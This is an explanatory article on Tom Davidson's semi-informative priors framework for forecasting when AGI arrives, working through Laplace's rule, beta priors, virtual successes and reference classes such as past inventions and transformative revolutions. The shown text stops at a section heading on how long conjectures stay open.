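# The semi-informative priors framework for forecasting when AGI arrives

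## The question the report asks, and why Laplace's rule answers it badly

The semi-informative priors framework estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by a given year. It relies on how long comparable inventions have taken and how much effort has gone into AI research so far without producing AGI. It does not use the capabilities of current AI systems as evidence. Tom Davidson published the method on March 25, 2021 in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His central estimate was about an 8% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

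Reducing the risks from advanced AI was one of Open Philanthropy's major focus areas, and the organisation wanted some idea of how soon such AI might come. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra was already working on the question by estimating how much computation it would take to train a very capable system and when someone could afford it. Davidson's job was to produce an estimate that did not depend on a detailed picture of how people will build AGI.

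### What counts as AGI, and why 2036

Davidson defines AGI as a computer program, or several programs together, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human can, at no greater cost. This standard is demanding, because a system that matched people but cost far more than their wages would fail it, and so would one that did most office work well but could not do the rest. The definition does not require robots, since it covers only cognitive tasks. A collection of narrower systems would qualify if together they covered the whole range of those tasks.

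The 2036 date comes from an earlier forecast. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. Davidson chose the same end point so that readers could compare the two estimates.

The two forecasts are only loosely comparable because they are about different events. Transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, is AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be less restrictive than AGI. Systems that sped up science enormously but lacked many ordinary human abilities would count as transformative, but not as AGI under Davidson's definition. So a figure for AGI somewhat below 10% need not contradict Karnofsky. Karnofsky also relied mostly on long conversations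 with a few AI researchers about which core problems in the field remained unsolved, a kind of evidence Davidson deliberately set aside.

### A forecaster in isolation

Davidson frames his question with a thought experiment. Suppose you went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the start of AI as a field. Once a year you receive a short message listing the inputs to AI research, such as the years of work researchers have put in and the computing power they have used, and whether AGI exists yet. You hear nothing about chess programs or neural networks. It is now the start of 2021, and every message so far has reported no AGI. How likely should you think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036?

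Davidson writes the answer as pr(AGI by 2036), meaning the degree of belief a sensible person could hold on this limited evidence, not an objective chance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this way of forecasting the outside view, in which you ask how similar undertakings have gone before you look at the particulars of your own. The isolated forecaster still knows some general history, for example that scientific fields sometimes reach very ambitious goals within a few decades, and that inventions which remake the whole economy are rare. But the forecaster has no sense of how far AI research has got. Davidson intends the result as a starting point, which someone who has followed the field can adjust up or down.

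### The sunrise problem

Pierre-Simon Laplace posed a similar question in the eighteenth century. If all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the *n* days so far, what is the probability that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace's question leaves out everything we know about why the sun rises, just as Davidson's leaves out everything we know about how AI works.

The fraction of past days on which the sun rose is a poor estimate of the probability that it will rise tomorrow. After only three days, the estimate would be 100%, and three sunrises don't justify certainty. Applied to AGI, the same method would put the chance of success at zero forever, because nobody has succeeded yet.

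Laplace did better by treating each day as what statisticians now call a Bernoulli trial. A Bernoulli trial has two possible outcomes, success and failure, and in a series of them the probability of success, *p*, is the same every time, whatever happened before. Coin tosses are the standard example. We know that *p* is 1/2 for a fair coin, but on Laplace's assumptions we have no idea what *p* is for the sun rising, so we need a way to spread our belief over the possible values.

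That spread of belief before any trial is called a prior. Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* between 0 and 1 alike, so *p* is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. People call this kind of prior uninformative because it is meant to express as much ignorance as possible. The average value of *p* under it is 1/2, so the probability of success on the first trial is also 1/2.

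Each result then changes the spread by Bayes' rule. The weight on each value of *p* is multiplied by the probability of that result under that value, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1 start with equal weight and the first trial fails. Failure had a probability of 0.1 under the first value and 0.9 under the second, so the low value now has nine times the weight of the high one. A long run of failures shifts belief further towards small values of *p*, though never all the way to zero.

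For the sun the push goes the other way. After *n* sunrises in a row the weight on each value is proportional to *pⁿ*, and the new average of *p*, which is the probability of a sunrise tomorrow, is

∫ *pⁿ⁺¹* d*p* ÷ ∫ *pⁿ* d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. More generally, after *s* successes in *n* trials the probability that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. An easy way to remember it is to imagine that you had seen two extra trials before the real ones began, one a success and the other a failure, and then to take the fraction of successes in the whole lot. Davidson calls these imaginary trials virtual observations.

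Philosophers have often criticized the rule. Zabell (1989), who traces its history from Thomas Bayes and Richard Price onwards, notes that John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed it. Forecasters still use it when they need a probability for something that has never happened.

### Sixty-four failures

To apply the rule to AGI, we can treat each calendar year as a trial that succeeds if someone builds AGI that year. If research began at the end of 1956, all 64 trials through 2020 failed. With *s* = 0 and *n* = 64, the probability of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. If 2021 also fails, the probability for 2022 drops to 1/67, and so on down to 1/81 for 2036.

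To get the chance of AGI at any point in those 16 years, first work out the chance that every one of them fails:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.802.

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or 19.8%. (The full report prints the last factor as 81/82, which would add a seventeenth year. Davidson's shorter companion piece, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives the correct product.) Extending the same calculation gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2085, after another 65 years of trying. In general, after *n* failures, the rule gives an even chance that the next *n* + 1 trials will all fail.

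Before Davidson, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had used Laplace's rule as one argument for a particular long-tailed distribution over AGI's arrival date, and people in the effective altruism community had discussed the idea informally. The rule's estimate of 20% by 2036 looks reasonable, but the predictions it would have made at the beginning show the problem with it.

### Even odds in the first year

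At the end of 1956, there had been no trials. With *n* = 0, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that researchers will build AGI in 1957. The chance that they fail for ten years running is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the probability of AGI by the end of 1966 is 91%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's guide to the framework, notes that the people at Dartmouth should have predicted this if Laplace's rule were the right tool. Anyone could have rejected that prediction in 1956, because very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and rarely in their first ten.

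The same thing happens with other events that have not yet occurred. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. On opening day, the rule gives a 50% chance that the building will collapse within a year, and after 19 uneventful years it still gives a 1/21 chance for the next year. For nuclear war, it starts at 50% in 1950, the first year after two countries had the weapons. In both cases we have good reasons to expect a lower number, other than how long the building has stood or the peace has held, but the rule leaves them out. Davidson points out that it would give the same predictions for building a ladder to the moon as for touching a goat.

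The mistake at the start still matters a lot after 64 years of evidence. If you begin with a 1% chance of success in the first year instead of 50%, and then update on the same 64 failures, pr(AGI by 2036) falls from 20% to about 9%. In Laplace's version, the failures are the only reason to doubt success next year. A more sensible forecaster would also consider how hard the project looked before anyone started. According to the essay on the rule's limitations, the starting point hardly matters once the record is long enough. Its example is how long Christianity will last, where 2,000 years of survival are plausibly the main evidence. But 64 years is a short record by comparison, at least if you think AGI might reasonably have taken one or more centuries.

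Picking a different uninformative prior does not help. The best-known alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more of its weight on values of *p* near 0 and near 1. Like Laplace's rule, it gives even odds of AGI in the first year, and it gives an 82% chance within ten. Each failure lowers its estimate more sharply, so its figure for 2036 is about 10%, roughly half of Laplace's. The number Davidson wants therefore depends on which standard way of expressing ignorance he picks. A third option, the Haldane prior, is worse, because after a single year of failure it gives AGI no chance of ever arriving.

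### The size of a trial

Davidson's other complaint is that the answer depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AGI makes a calendar year the natural choice. With two-year trials, the first decade holds five trials and the chance of AGI within it is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. With one-month trials, the decade holds 120 trials and the chance is 1 − 1/121, or 99%. (A footnote in the full report gives 99.2%, the monthly answer, for two-year trials as well.) The results differ because Laplace's rule gives the first trial even odds whatever its length, and even odds of AGI in January 1957 is a much stronger claim than even odds over two years.

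It is worth seeing how far this problem reaches, because it hardly touches the forecast for 2036:

| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036, after failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83.3% | 19.5% |
| One year | 90.9% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99.2% | 20.0% |

Dividing time into shorter trials multiplies the past failures and the future trials by the same factor, and once there are more than a handful of each, the two virtual observations make little difference. Trial length matters when the record is short. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another decade without an earthquake at 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%.

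Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. If an event has not happened in *T* years of observation, they put the probability that it will not happen in the next *t* years at 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For AGI, with *T* = 64 and *t* = 16, that is 0.8, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is again 20%. Since removing the arbitrary trial length does not change the forecast, nearly all of the problem with the 2036 figure comes from Davidson's other complaint, the even odds at the start. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is still too aggressive where there was good reason to expect a long wait, and they refer readers to semi-informative priors for such cases.

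His remedy deals with both. You use comparable projects to estimate how likely success was over some period, then set the first-trial chance to match. If you think AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of effort, and you use one virtual success, the first-trial chance is 1/181 with yearly trials and 1/2161 with monthly trials. Either way, the probability of AGI by 2036, given the failures up to 2020, is 6.2%.

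### Four inputs in place of Laplace's

In Davidson's framework the chance of success on the first trial is therefore something the forecaster has to choose and defend, and so are three other things that the 20% calculation took for granted. He calls a full set of choices an update rule. When common sense and comparable past cases guide the choices, the resulting distribution over AGI's arrival is a semi-informative prior. The inputs are:

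- The first-trial probability is the chance, judged before any effort, that the first trial succeeds; Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly you hold that first judgement, with smaller numbers letting each failure lower the estimate more; Laplace's value is 1.
- The regime start date is the date from which failures count as evidence; the 20% figure uses 1956.
- The trial definition is the unit of effort that counts as one attempt; the 20% figure uses a calendar year, and the alternatives measure research work or computing power.

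## How the estimate falls with each failure

The first-trial probability and the number of virtual successes together describe what a forecaster believes before anyone has tried to build AGI. Laplace's uniform prior fixes both. Davidson replaces it with a family of priors called beta distributions, which are convenient because you can calculate the effect of each later failure by hand.

### Imaginary trials

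A beta distribution is a way of spreading belief over the numbers between 0 and 1. Here those numbers are the possible values of *p*, the chance that a single trial produces AGI. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to

*p*ᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹.

If α and β both equal 1, the exponents are zero and every value of *p* gets the same weight, so Laplace's uniform prior belongs to the family. The Jeffreys prior also belongs to it, with α and β both equal to 1/2. A larger α shifts weight towards high values of *p*, and a larger β shifts it towards low ones. The average value of *p* is α/(α + β).

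A failure has probability 1 − *p*, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of *p* by 1 − *p*. This adds one to the exponent of 1 − *p*, so after rescaling, the result is another beta distribution with β larger by one. A success would have added one to α instead. So α and β count successes and failures, starting from values called the virtual successes and virtual failures. Laplace's rule starts with one of each, but they can take other values and don't have to be whole numbers.

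Davidson believes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced virtual observations in *The Logical Foundations of Probability*. Carnap's "logical width", the share of possibilities in which a proposition is true, corresponds closely to the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, Carnap's method and Davidson's are mathematically equivalent. Other writers had also proposed beta distributions as a generalisation of Laplace's rule. In a brief search, Davidson found nobody who had treated the start date and the definition of a trial as further choices.

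### From 1/300 to 4.2%

Write the first-trial probability as 1/*N* and the number of virtual successes as *v*. The first-trial probability is the share of virtual observations that succeeded, so there must be *vN* of them in total, of which *v*(*N* − 1) are failures. With *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, for example, you start as if you had seen one success and 299 failures. After *n* real failures you still have *v* successes, but the total number of observations has grown to *vN* + *n*. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

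*v*/(*vN* + *n*) = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

In the denominator, *N* reflects how hard you initially thought the task was, and *n*/*v* is the amount the failures have added. Each failure adds 1 when *v* = 1. It adds 2 when *v* = 0.5 and 0.1 when *v* = 10.

The estimate falls because each failure is slight evidence that *p* was low all along, not because AGI gets harder to build. The model keeps *p* constant, and as Epoch AI points out, the chance you give to success next year is a belief about *p* rather than *p* itself.

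To get the chance of success over several trials, take the case *v* = 1, where the algebra is easiest. After *n* failures, the next trial fails with probability (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). If it does fail, *n* goes up by one, so the trial after that fails with probability (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1). The chance that *m* trials in a row all fail is

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

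Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, as in the Laplace calculation, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtract that from 1, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Davidson's central value for *N* is about 300, which he gets from comparable inventions. After 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020, the probability of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. This is his central estimate when a trial is a calendar year.

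Putting *N* = 2 into the same formula gives 16/81, or 19.8%, which is the Laplace figure. Both calculations use the same start date, trial length and number of virtual successes, so the drop from 20% to 4% comes entirely from the first-trial probability. The Laplace figure was already close to the maximum. Even if you had been practically certain of success in the first year, with *N* barely above 1, the formula would now give at most 16/80, or 20%.

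You can also read a date off the formula. Before any trials, *n* = 0, and setting *m* = *N* − 1 makes the chance of success exactly one half. So with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* means even odds of success within the first *N* − 1 trials. For *N* = 300 that is 299 years, which takes us to the end of 2255. After *n* failures the even-odds point lies another *N* − 1 + *n* trials away, so each year without AGI pushes the date back by two years: one year has gone by, and the remaining wait has grown by one. By the end of 2020 it had moved to 2383. (This applies to the calendar-year version on its own. Counting research effort or computing power brings AGI a good deal closer.)

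### Early doubt makes failure matter less

Davidson explains the role of the first-trial probability with an example about rain. You arrive in a country you know little about, and it doesn't rain for the first 10 days. If your first-trial probability was 1/2 and you use one virtual success, your estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow is now 1/(2 + 10) = 1/12, a sixth of what it was. If you started at 1/50, your estimate is now 1/(50 + 10) = 1/60, only a sixth lower.

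Measured in days, the two changes are the same size. The wait for an even chance of rain goes from 1 day to 11 if you started at 1/2, and from 49 days to 59 if you started at 1/50. Ten extra days is a much bigger change for someone who thought it might well rain tomorrow than for someone who thought they were in a desert.

It takes *vN* failures to halve the estimate, because there are then as many real trials as imaginary ones. With one virtual success, 100 failures bring an estimate of 1/100 down to 1/200, and it takes 200 more to reach 1/400. Also with one virtual success, someone who began at 1/10 and saw ten failures has exactly the same beliefs about *p* as someone who began at 1/20 and has seen none, so further evidence would affect them identically.

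For AGI, the 64 failures lower a first-trial probability of 1/300 to a yearly chance of 1/364. If you ignored the failures and kept using 1/300, you would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 5.2% instead of 4.2%. The lack of success since 1956 is therefore a rather weak argument here, because it lowers the forecast by only one percentage point and most of the doubt comes from the low starting probability. The failures matter much more with a more optimistic first-trial probability of 1/100, where they reduce the forecast from 15% to 8.9%.

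### How firmly to hold the first judgement

Two people can agree that the first year has a 1/100 chance of success and still disagree about how much they would learn from a failure. One may think *p* must be very close to 1/100, while the other thinks it could easily be ten times higher or a hundred times lower, with 1/100 as the average. The number of virtual successes, *v*, expresses this difference. When the first-trial probability is small, the standard deviation of *p* (the usual measure of spread) is about 1/√*v* times its average. For an average of 1%, that is about 3 percentage points at *v* = 0.1, 1 point at *v* = 1, and 0.3 points at *v* = 10.

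Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, suggested connecting the choice of *v* to the past cases used to choose *N*. If AGI closely resembled one type of project, and projects of that type had all been about equally hard, you could be confident about its difficulty and use a high *v*. If it resembled several types that differed in average difficulty and each varied a lot internally, a low *v* would be appropriate. AGI loosely resembles several types of project but closely resembles none, which is a reason not to use a high *v* but doesn't determine a particular value.

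Davidson's main way of choosing is to ask which updates look sensible. Suppose you start at 1/100 and then learn of 50 years of failure, and later of 50 more:

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

He finds the update at 0.1 much too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising if you thought the yearly chance was 1/100. He finds the update at 10 much too small, because a century of failure is somewhat surprising and should lower the estimate below 1/110. The updates at 1 seem most reasonable to him, followed by those at 0.5. He expects readers to differ a little, but would be surprised if many preferred values far outside the range of 0.5 to 2.

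Unsurprising evidence should sometimes change your estimate a lot. Suppose a machine has one button, and you think there is a 1% chance that it works every time and a 99% chance that it never works. Your estimate that the first press will work is 1/100. You press the button and nothing happens, as you expected, yet your estimate for the next press should drop to zero.

Using 0.1 virtual successes expresses a milder version of the same opinion. With an average of 1/100, it puts more than half the weight on yearly chances below 1 in 10,000, and about 2% on chances above 1 in 10. Fifty failures remove nearly all the weight from the high values, which had kept the average up. Davidson gives much the same explanation in a footnote, and he accepts that the large update would be right if we knew AGI to be either very easy or very hard. His disagreement is therefore with the starting opinion. That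 seems the better objection, since little known in 1956 supported such a split.

Surprise at a long run of failures is also a weak argument against *v* = 10. Davidson puts the probability of a century of failure at about 37%, which is correct if the yearly chance is exactly 1/100. But someone who is unsure of *p* should expect long runs of failure more often. With one virtual success, the probability is 99/199, or about 50%, so a century of failure would not be surprising. A stronger objection is that choosing 10 virtual successes assumes too much knowledge. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, it is equivalent to having watched 1,000 earlier trials of the same difficulty, ten of them successful, and we have no such record for anything much like AGI.

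These arguments rule out the extremes better than they support the particular range from 0.5 to 1. Davidson has two further reasons for that range but gives neither much weight. First, he thinks smaller values of *p* should always be more likely than larger ones, so that *p* is more likely to lie below 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000. This requires *v* to be no more than 1, because above 1 the probability density falls as *p* approaches zero. Second, one virtual success is convenient because it gives the simple rule about even odds within *N* − 1 trials, whereas with 0.5 the chance of success within *N* trials is about 42%. Measuring how widely completion times vary among comparable projects might give a better estimate of *v*, but Davidson relies on judgement.

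### What the choice does to the forecast

Fortunately the forecast for 2036 doesn't depend much on where in the range you settle. Davidson calculated it for seven values of *v* and three first-trial probabilities, with yearly trials starting in 1956:

| First-trial probability | *v* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.25 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 | *v* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
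| 1/300 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.93% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

At 1/300, lowering *v*, the number of virtual successes, from 1 to 0.5 lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%. At 1/1000 the forecast hardly changes, because past failures caused so little updating. Raising *v* can at most cancel the update from past failures, so the forecast for 1/300 cannot exceed 5.2%, but lowering *v* makes that update larger without limit, so the forecast can fall as close to zero as you like. Anyone who wants to use *v* to argue for a very low probability therefore has to defend a value well below 0.5, along with the belief that AGI was always going to be either easy or nearly impossible.

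The table may also exaggerate the difference, because it holds the first-trial probability fixed. You might instead choose that probability by asking how likely success was within the first 100 years. If your answer is about 50%, you need a first-trial probability of 1/100 with one virtual success, but closer to 1/50 with half of one. The forecasts for 2036 are then 8.9% and 8.0%, a gap of 0.9 percentage points instead of 2.5. But Davidson notes that if you assume even odds of success within the first 50 years, the forecasts are 12% and 8.9%, so the number of virtual successes still matters for someone who was very optimistic in 1956.

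The gap between the two estimates widens over longer periods. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 33% at *v* = 1 and 23% at *v* = 0.5. This is a reduction of a little under a third, about the same proportion as for 2036, but it now amounts to ten percentage points. The two versions differ most in the probability they give to a very long wait. Starting from 1/300, the chance that 1,200 years of effort would not be enough is 20% with one virtual success and 33% with half of one. For 10,000 years the figures are 3% and 12%. Someone interested mainly in the next few decades can ignore most of this difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone planning for later centuries.

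### Why count successes and not all the observations

It may seem odd to measure firmness by virtual successes alone. A more obvious measure would be the total number of virtual observations, because 20 imaginary trials ought to carry as much weight as 20 real ones. Call that total *o*. Since *o* = *vN*, the chance of success on the next trial becomes

1/(*N* + *Nn*/*o*).

*N* now appears twice, so changing the first-trial probability changes both the starting value and how much each failure adds. Davidson wants to be able to adjust one without changing the other.

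He gives an example with 20 virtual observations. If the first-trial probability is 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/3 after ten failures and 1/4 after twenty, which he considers very stubborn. If the first-trial probability is 1/500, the estimate falls to 1/750 after ten failures and 1/1000 after twenty, so it halves after a run of failures that almost anyone would have expected. (The report misprints the last figure as 1/100.) If the number of virtual successes is set at 10 instead, the estimate that starts at 1/2 falls exactly as before, but the one that starts at 1/500 falls only to 1/501 and then 1/502, which is also stubborn.

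This argument partly depends on the idea that expected failures shouldn't move you much, which is unreliable, as the example of the machine with one button showed. A better reason to count successes is that how precisely you know a rare event's probability, relative to the size of that probability, depends on how many times you have seen the event happen. You can learn a fair amount about a coin from twenty tosses, but you can learn almost nothing from twenty trials about whether a rare event happens once in 500 trials or once in 5,000, because you will probably not see it at all. This is why the spread of *p* relative to its average is about 1/√*v* for any small first-trial probability, and why the same *v* can express the same degree of confidence at 1/100 and at 1/1000.

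## Choosing the first-trial probability from comparable inventions

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input. It is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody can measure how difficult AGI was before anyone had tried to build it. Davidson therefore looks for reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect, and estimates a value from each.

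Davidson lists several reference classes, each of which highlights a different feature of the AGI project. He draws a constraint (an upper limit, a lower limit or a single estimate) on the first-trial probability from each class, using data where it is available and his own judgement otherwise. He then weighs the constraints by how relevant each class seems to AGI.

Past cases usually tell you how often people succeeded within some period, so you need a way to turn that into a first-trial probability. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* gives a chance of *m*/(*N* − 1 + *m*) of success within the first *m* years. If you want that chance to equal *C*, you need

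*N* = 1 + *m*(1 − *C*)/*C*.

Davidson illustrates this with made-up data. If researchers solved a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years of starting on them, that class would suggest *N* = 1 + 20 × 3 = 61, or a first-trial probability of 1/61. Unless noted otherwise, the calculations below use yearly trials, a 1956 start and one virtual success. A year counts as a trial only if a serious field was still working on the problem that year.

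### What ambitious research fields have achieved

Davidson gives most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to develop. A supplement to his report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, defines a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will be possible eventually and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. Surveys of AI researchers suggested that AGI met both conditions, and one count found forty organisations working on it. The human brain also shows that general intelligence can exist, though perhaps only in living tissue.

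To show what research can do in a century or less, the supplement lists some of its successes:

| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: atomic bomb | 15 |
| 1927: role of DNA in heredity unknown | 1957: relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| 1900: mostly folk remedies for infections | 1962: most of today's antibiotic classes on the market | 62 |
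| 1900: no sustained, controlled aeroplane flight | 1969: moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: more than 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| 1895: electrons and energy quanta unknown | 1970: standard model of particle physics | 75 |
| 1880: electrification begins in the US and Britain | 1960: electrification complete | 80 |
| 1789: Lavoisier's definition of an element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
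| 1927: role of DNA in heredity unknown | 2020: fast DNA sequencing and gene editing | 93 |
| 1881: first solar panel | 2017: solar panels supply 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| 1712: first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam supplies 80% of power in the US | 148 |

There are eleven examples here, counting the two DNA milestones separately. Their median is 75 years and their mean is 78, matching the figures Davidson reports.

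If AGI took about as long as the inventions in the table did, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson's optimistic estimate is 1/50, which gives even odds of success within about 50 years. That estimate suits someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker inventions.

Davidson's examples are biased because he chose them for having succeeded. *Some examples of technology timelines*, an essay that looks for comparisons to AGI, also considers flying cars, which are possible in principle but never caught on, and perpetual motion machines, which physicists have shown to be impossible. In 1956 nobody could be sure that AGI wouldn't turn out like one of these. Davidson reduces the first-trial probability by a factor of three to allow for this, and his conservative estimate is 1/300, or a 25% chance of success in the first century. He has other reasons for caution. AGI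 may be more ambitious than anything in the table. It may take the form of thousands of specialised systems that need several separate breakthroughs. And researchers may be less likely to reach a goal they set in advance than to find something valuable while exploring.

The factor of three is a guess, and the central forecast depends on it. Cutting the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/300 halves the chance of success within a century, from 50% to 25%. The result would be the same if, for every project like those in the table, there was another that seemed equally promising but had no chance. If there were nine hopeless projects for each good one, the chance within a century would be 5%, the first-trial probability would be about 1/1900, and the forecast for 2036 would be 0.8% instead of 4.2%. The table doesn't show which ratio is more accurate.

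Davidson has two reasons for keeping the correction modest. First, researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a long run of trials is a sign that the work is promising. Second, experts think AGI is feasible, which makes it more like the projects that succeeded. The second reason fits awkwardly with his thought experiment about the isolated forecaster, because experts surveyed in the 2010s had watched AI improve, and that presumably contributed to their opinion that AGI is feasible.

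Some features of the table have the opposite effect. The entries for computers, electrification, solar panels and steam engines mostly measure how long a technology took to spread after its invention. Davidson defines AGI as arriving when the program exists, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Without those four entries, the median falls to 69 years and the mean to 61. Many of the end points were also not goals at the start. In 1895, for example, nobody was trying to build a theory of forces that physicists had not yet discovered. So the table is better evidence of how much research can achieve in 75 years than of how long researchers take to reach a goal they have announced.

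This evidence is enough for Davidson's main use of it, which is to set a lower bound. He thinks it would be overconfident to give AGI less than a 3% chance within a century of sustained effort, or less than 1% within 30 years, and both thresholds correspond to a first-trial probability of about 1/3000. The summary that Open Philanthropy published with the report favours at least a 5% chance in the first 50 years, which raises the bound to roughly 1/1000. The 1/3000 bound is fairly robust, since the first-trial probability stays above it even after the harsh correction for nine hopeless projects, though that correction would take the probability below 1/1000.

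### Other fields have goals too

Much of the case for taking AGI seriously is that a whole field is trying to build it. The same reasoning should give similar chances to the things other fields are trying to build. If those chances added up to several world-changing inventions every decade, something would be wrong with the reasoning.

Davidson assumes that in 2020 research fields were pursuing ten technologies that might transform society, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive per decade. From this he gets an upper bound of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. Anyone who expects fewer than 0.25 per decade gets a tighter bound of 1/300.

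If ten technologies together average half a success per decade, each has a 5% chance per decade, or about 1/200 a year. This is the yearly chance now, after the failures each technology has already had, so the first-trial probability can be higher. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the ten years after *n* failed years is 10/(*N* + *n* + 9). This equals 5% when *N* + *n* = 191, and 2.5% when *N* + *n* = 391. Davidson's bounds of 1/100 and 1/300 therefore fit these rates if the ten technologies have about 91 failed years behind them on average, which seems a long time for a list of current projects. With the 64 years that AGI itself had by 2020, the bounds would be 1/127 and 1/327, and with only 20 years they would be 1/171 and 1/371.

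These differences matter less than the other doubts about the argument, and Davidson puts little weight on it. The choice of which technologies to count is rather arbitrary, and most candidates are not central to their fields in the way AGI is to AI research. His figure of 0.5 per decade is also a judgement. In addition, the argument limits only the average probability of the ten technologies. If AGI had a 20% chance of arriving in the next decade and the other nine had 3% each, the expected number of arrivals would be 0.47, still within the limit. So the argument constrains the probability of AGI only for someone who has no reason to think AGI more likely than the rest.

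### Two revolutions in ten thousand years

People sometimes dismiss AGI as unlikely because it would change the world so much. Davidson tries to quantify this objection by grouping AGI with earlier developments that transformed work and society, and asking how often such developments occur. He includes AGI in this group because it would make it possible to automate nearly all the mental work people do.

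He suggests two good candidates, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution is the less controversial choice, since many consider it the most transformative event in recorded history, as Muehlhauser notes. Two events in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, and a first-trial probability of 1/5000 would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at only 0.3%.

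But this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equivalent to a year in the twentieth century, when technology was changing far faster. Davidson assumes instead that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to the amount of technological progress in that year. On this assumption he gets about 1/130 for a modern year, some 38 times the naive rate, which amounts to treating 10,000 years of history as about 260 years of progress at the modern pace. AGI is only one way technology could transform society, so 1/130 should be an upper bound on its own annual chance. This bound corresponds to a 7.7% chance of AGI by 2036.

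The weighting by progress seems sensible, but the result depends almost entirely on it, and there are only two events to check it against. If you count one transformative event instead of two, the bound drops to about 1/260. Davidson accepts that no past development may have had an impact comparable to AGI's, and you can't estimate a rate from zero events without a further assumption. The bound is also generous, because it lets AGI account for the whole chance of a transformation. If you thought AGI made up half of that chance, you would get about 1/260 again.

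This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about ten current technologies, where Davidson allowed for up to one transformative arrival every 20 years. Here the limit is one every 130 years, so he must mean something much weaker by "transformative" when he applies it to the ten. If the stronger meaning applied in both places and AGI had only an equal share of the chance, its first-trial probability would be about 1/1200 and the forecast for 2036 would be near 1%, at the bottom of Davidson's range. One plausible reply is that AGI is a much better candidate for the next transformation than the other nine. But then the limit from the ten technologies, which depends on treating them all alike, is no longer much evidence about AGI.

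### How long conjectures stay open

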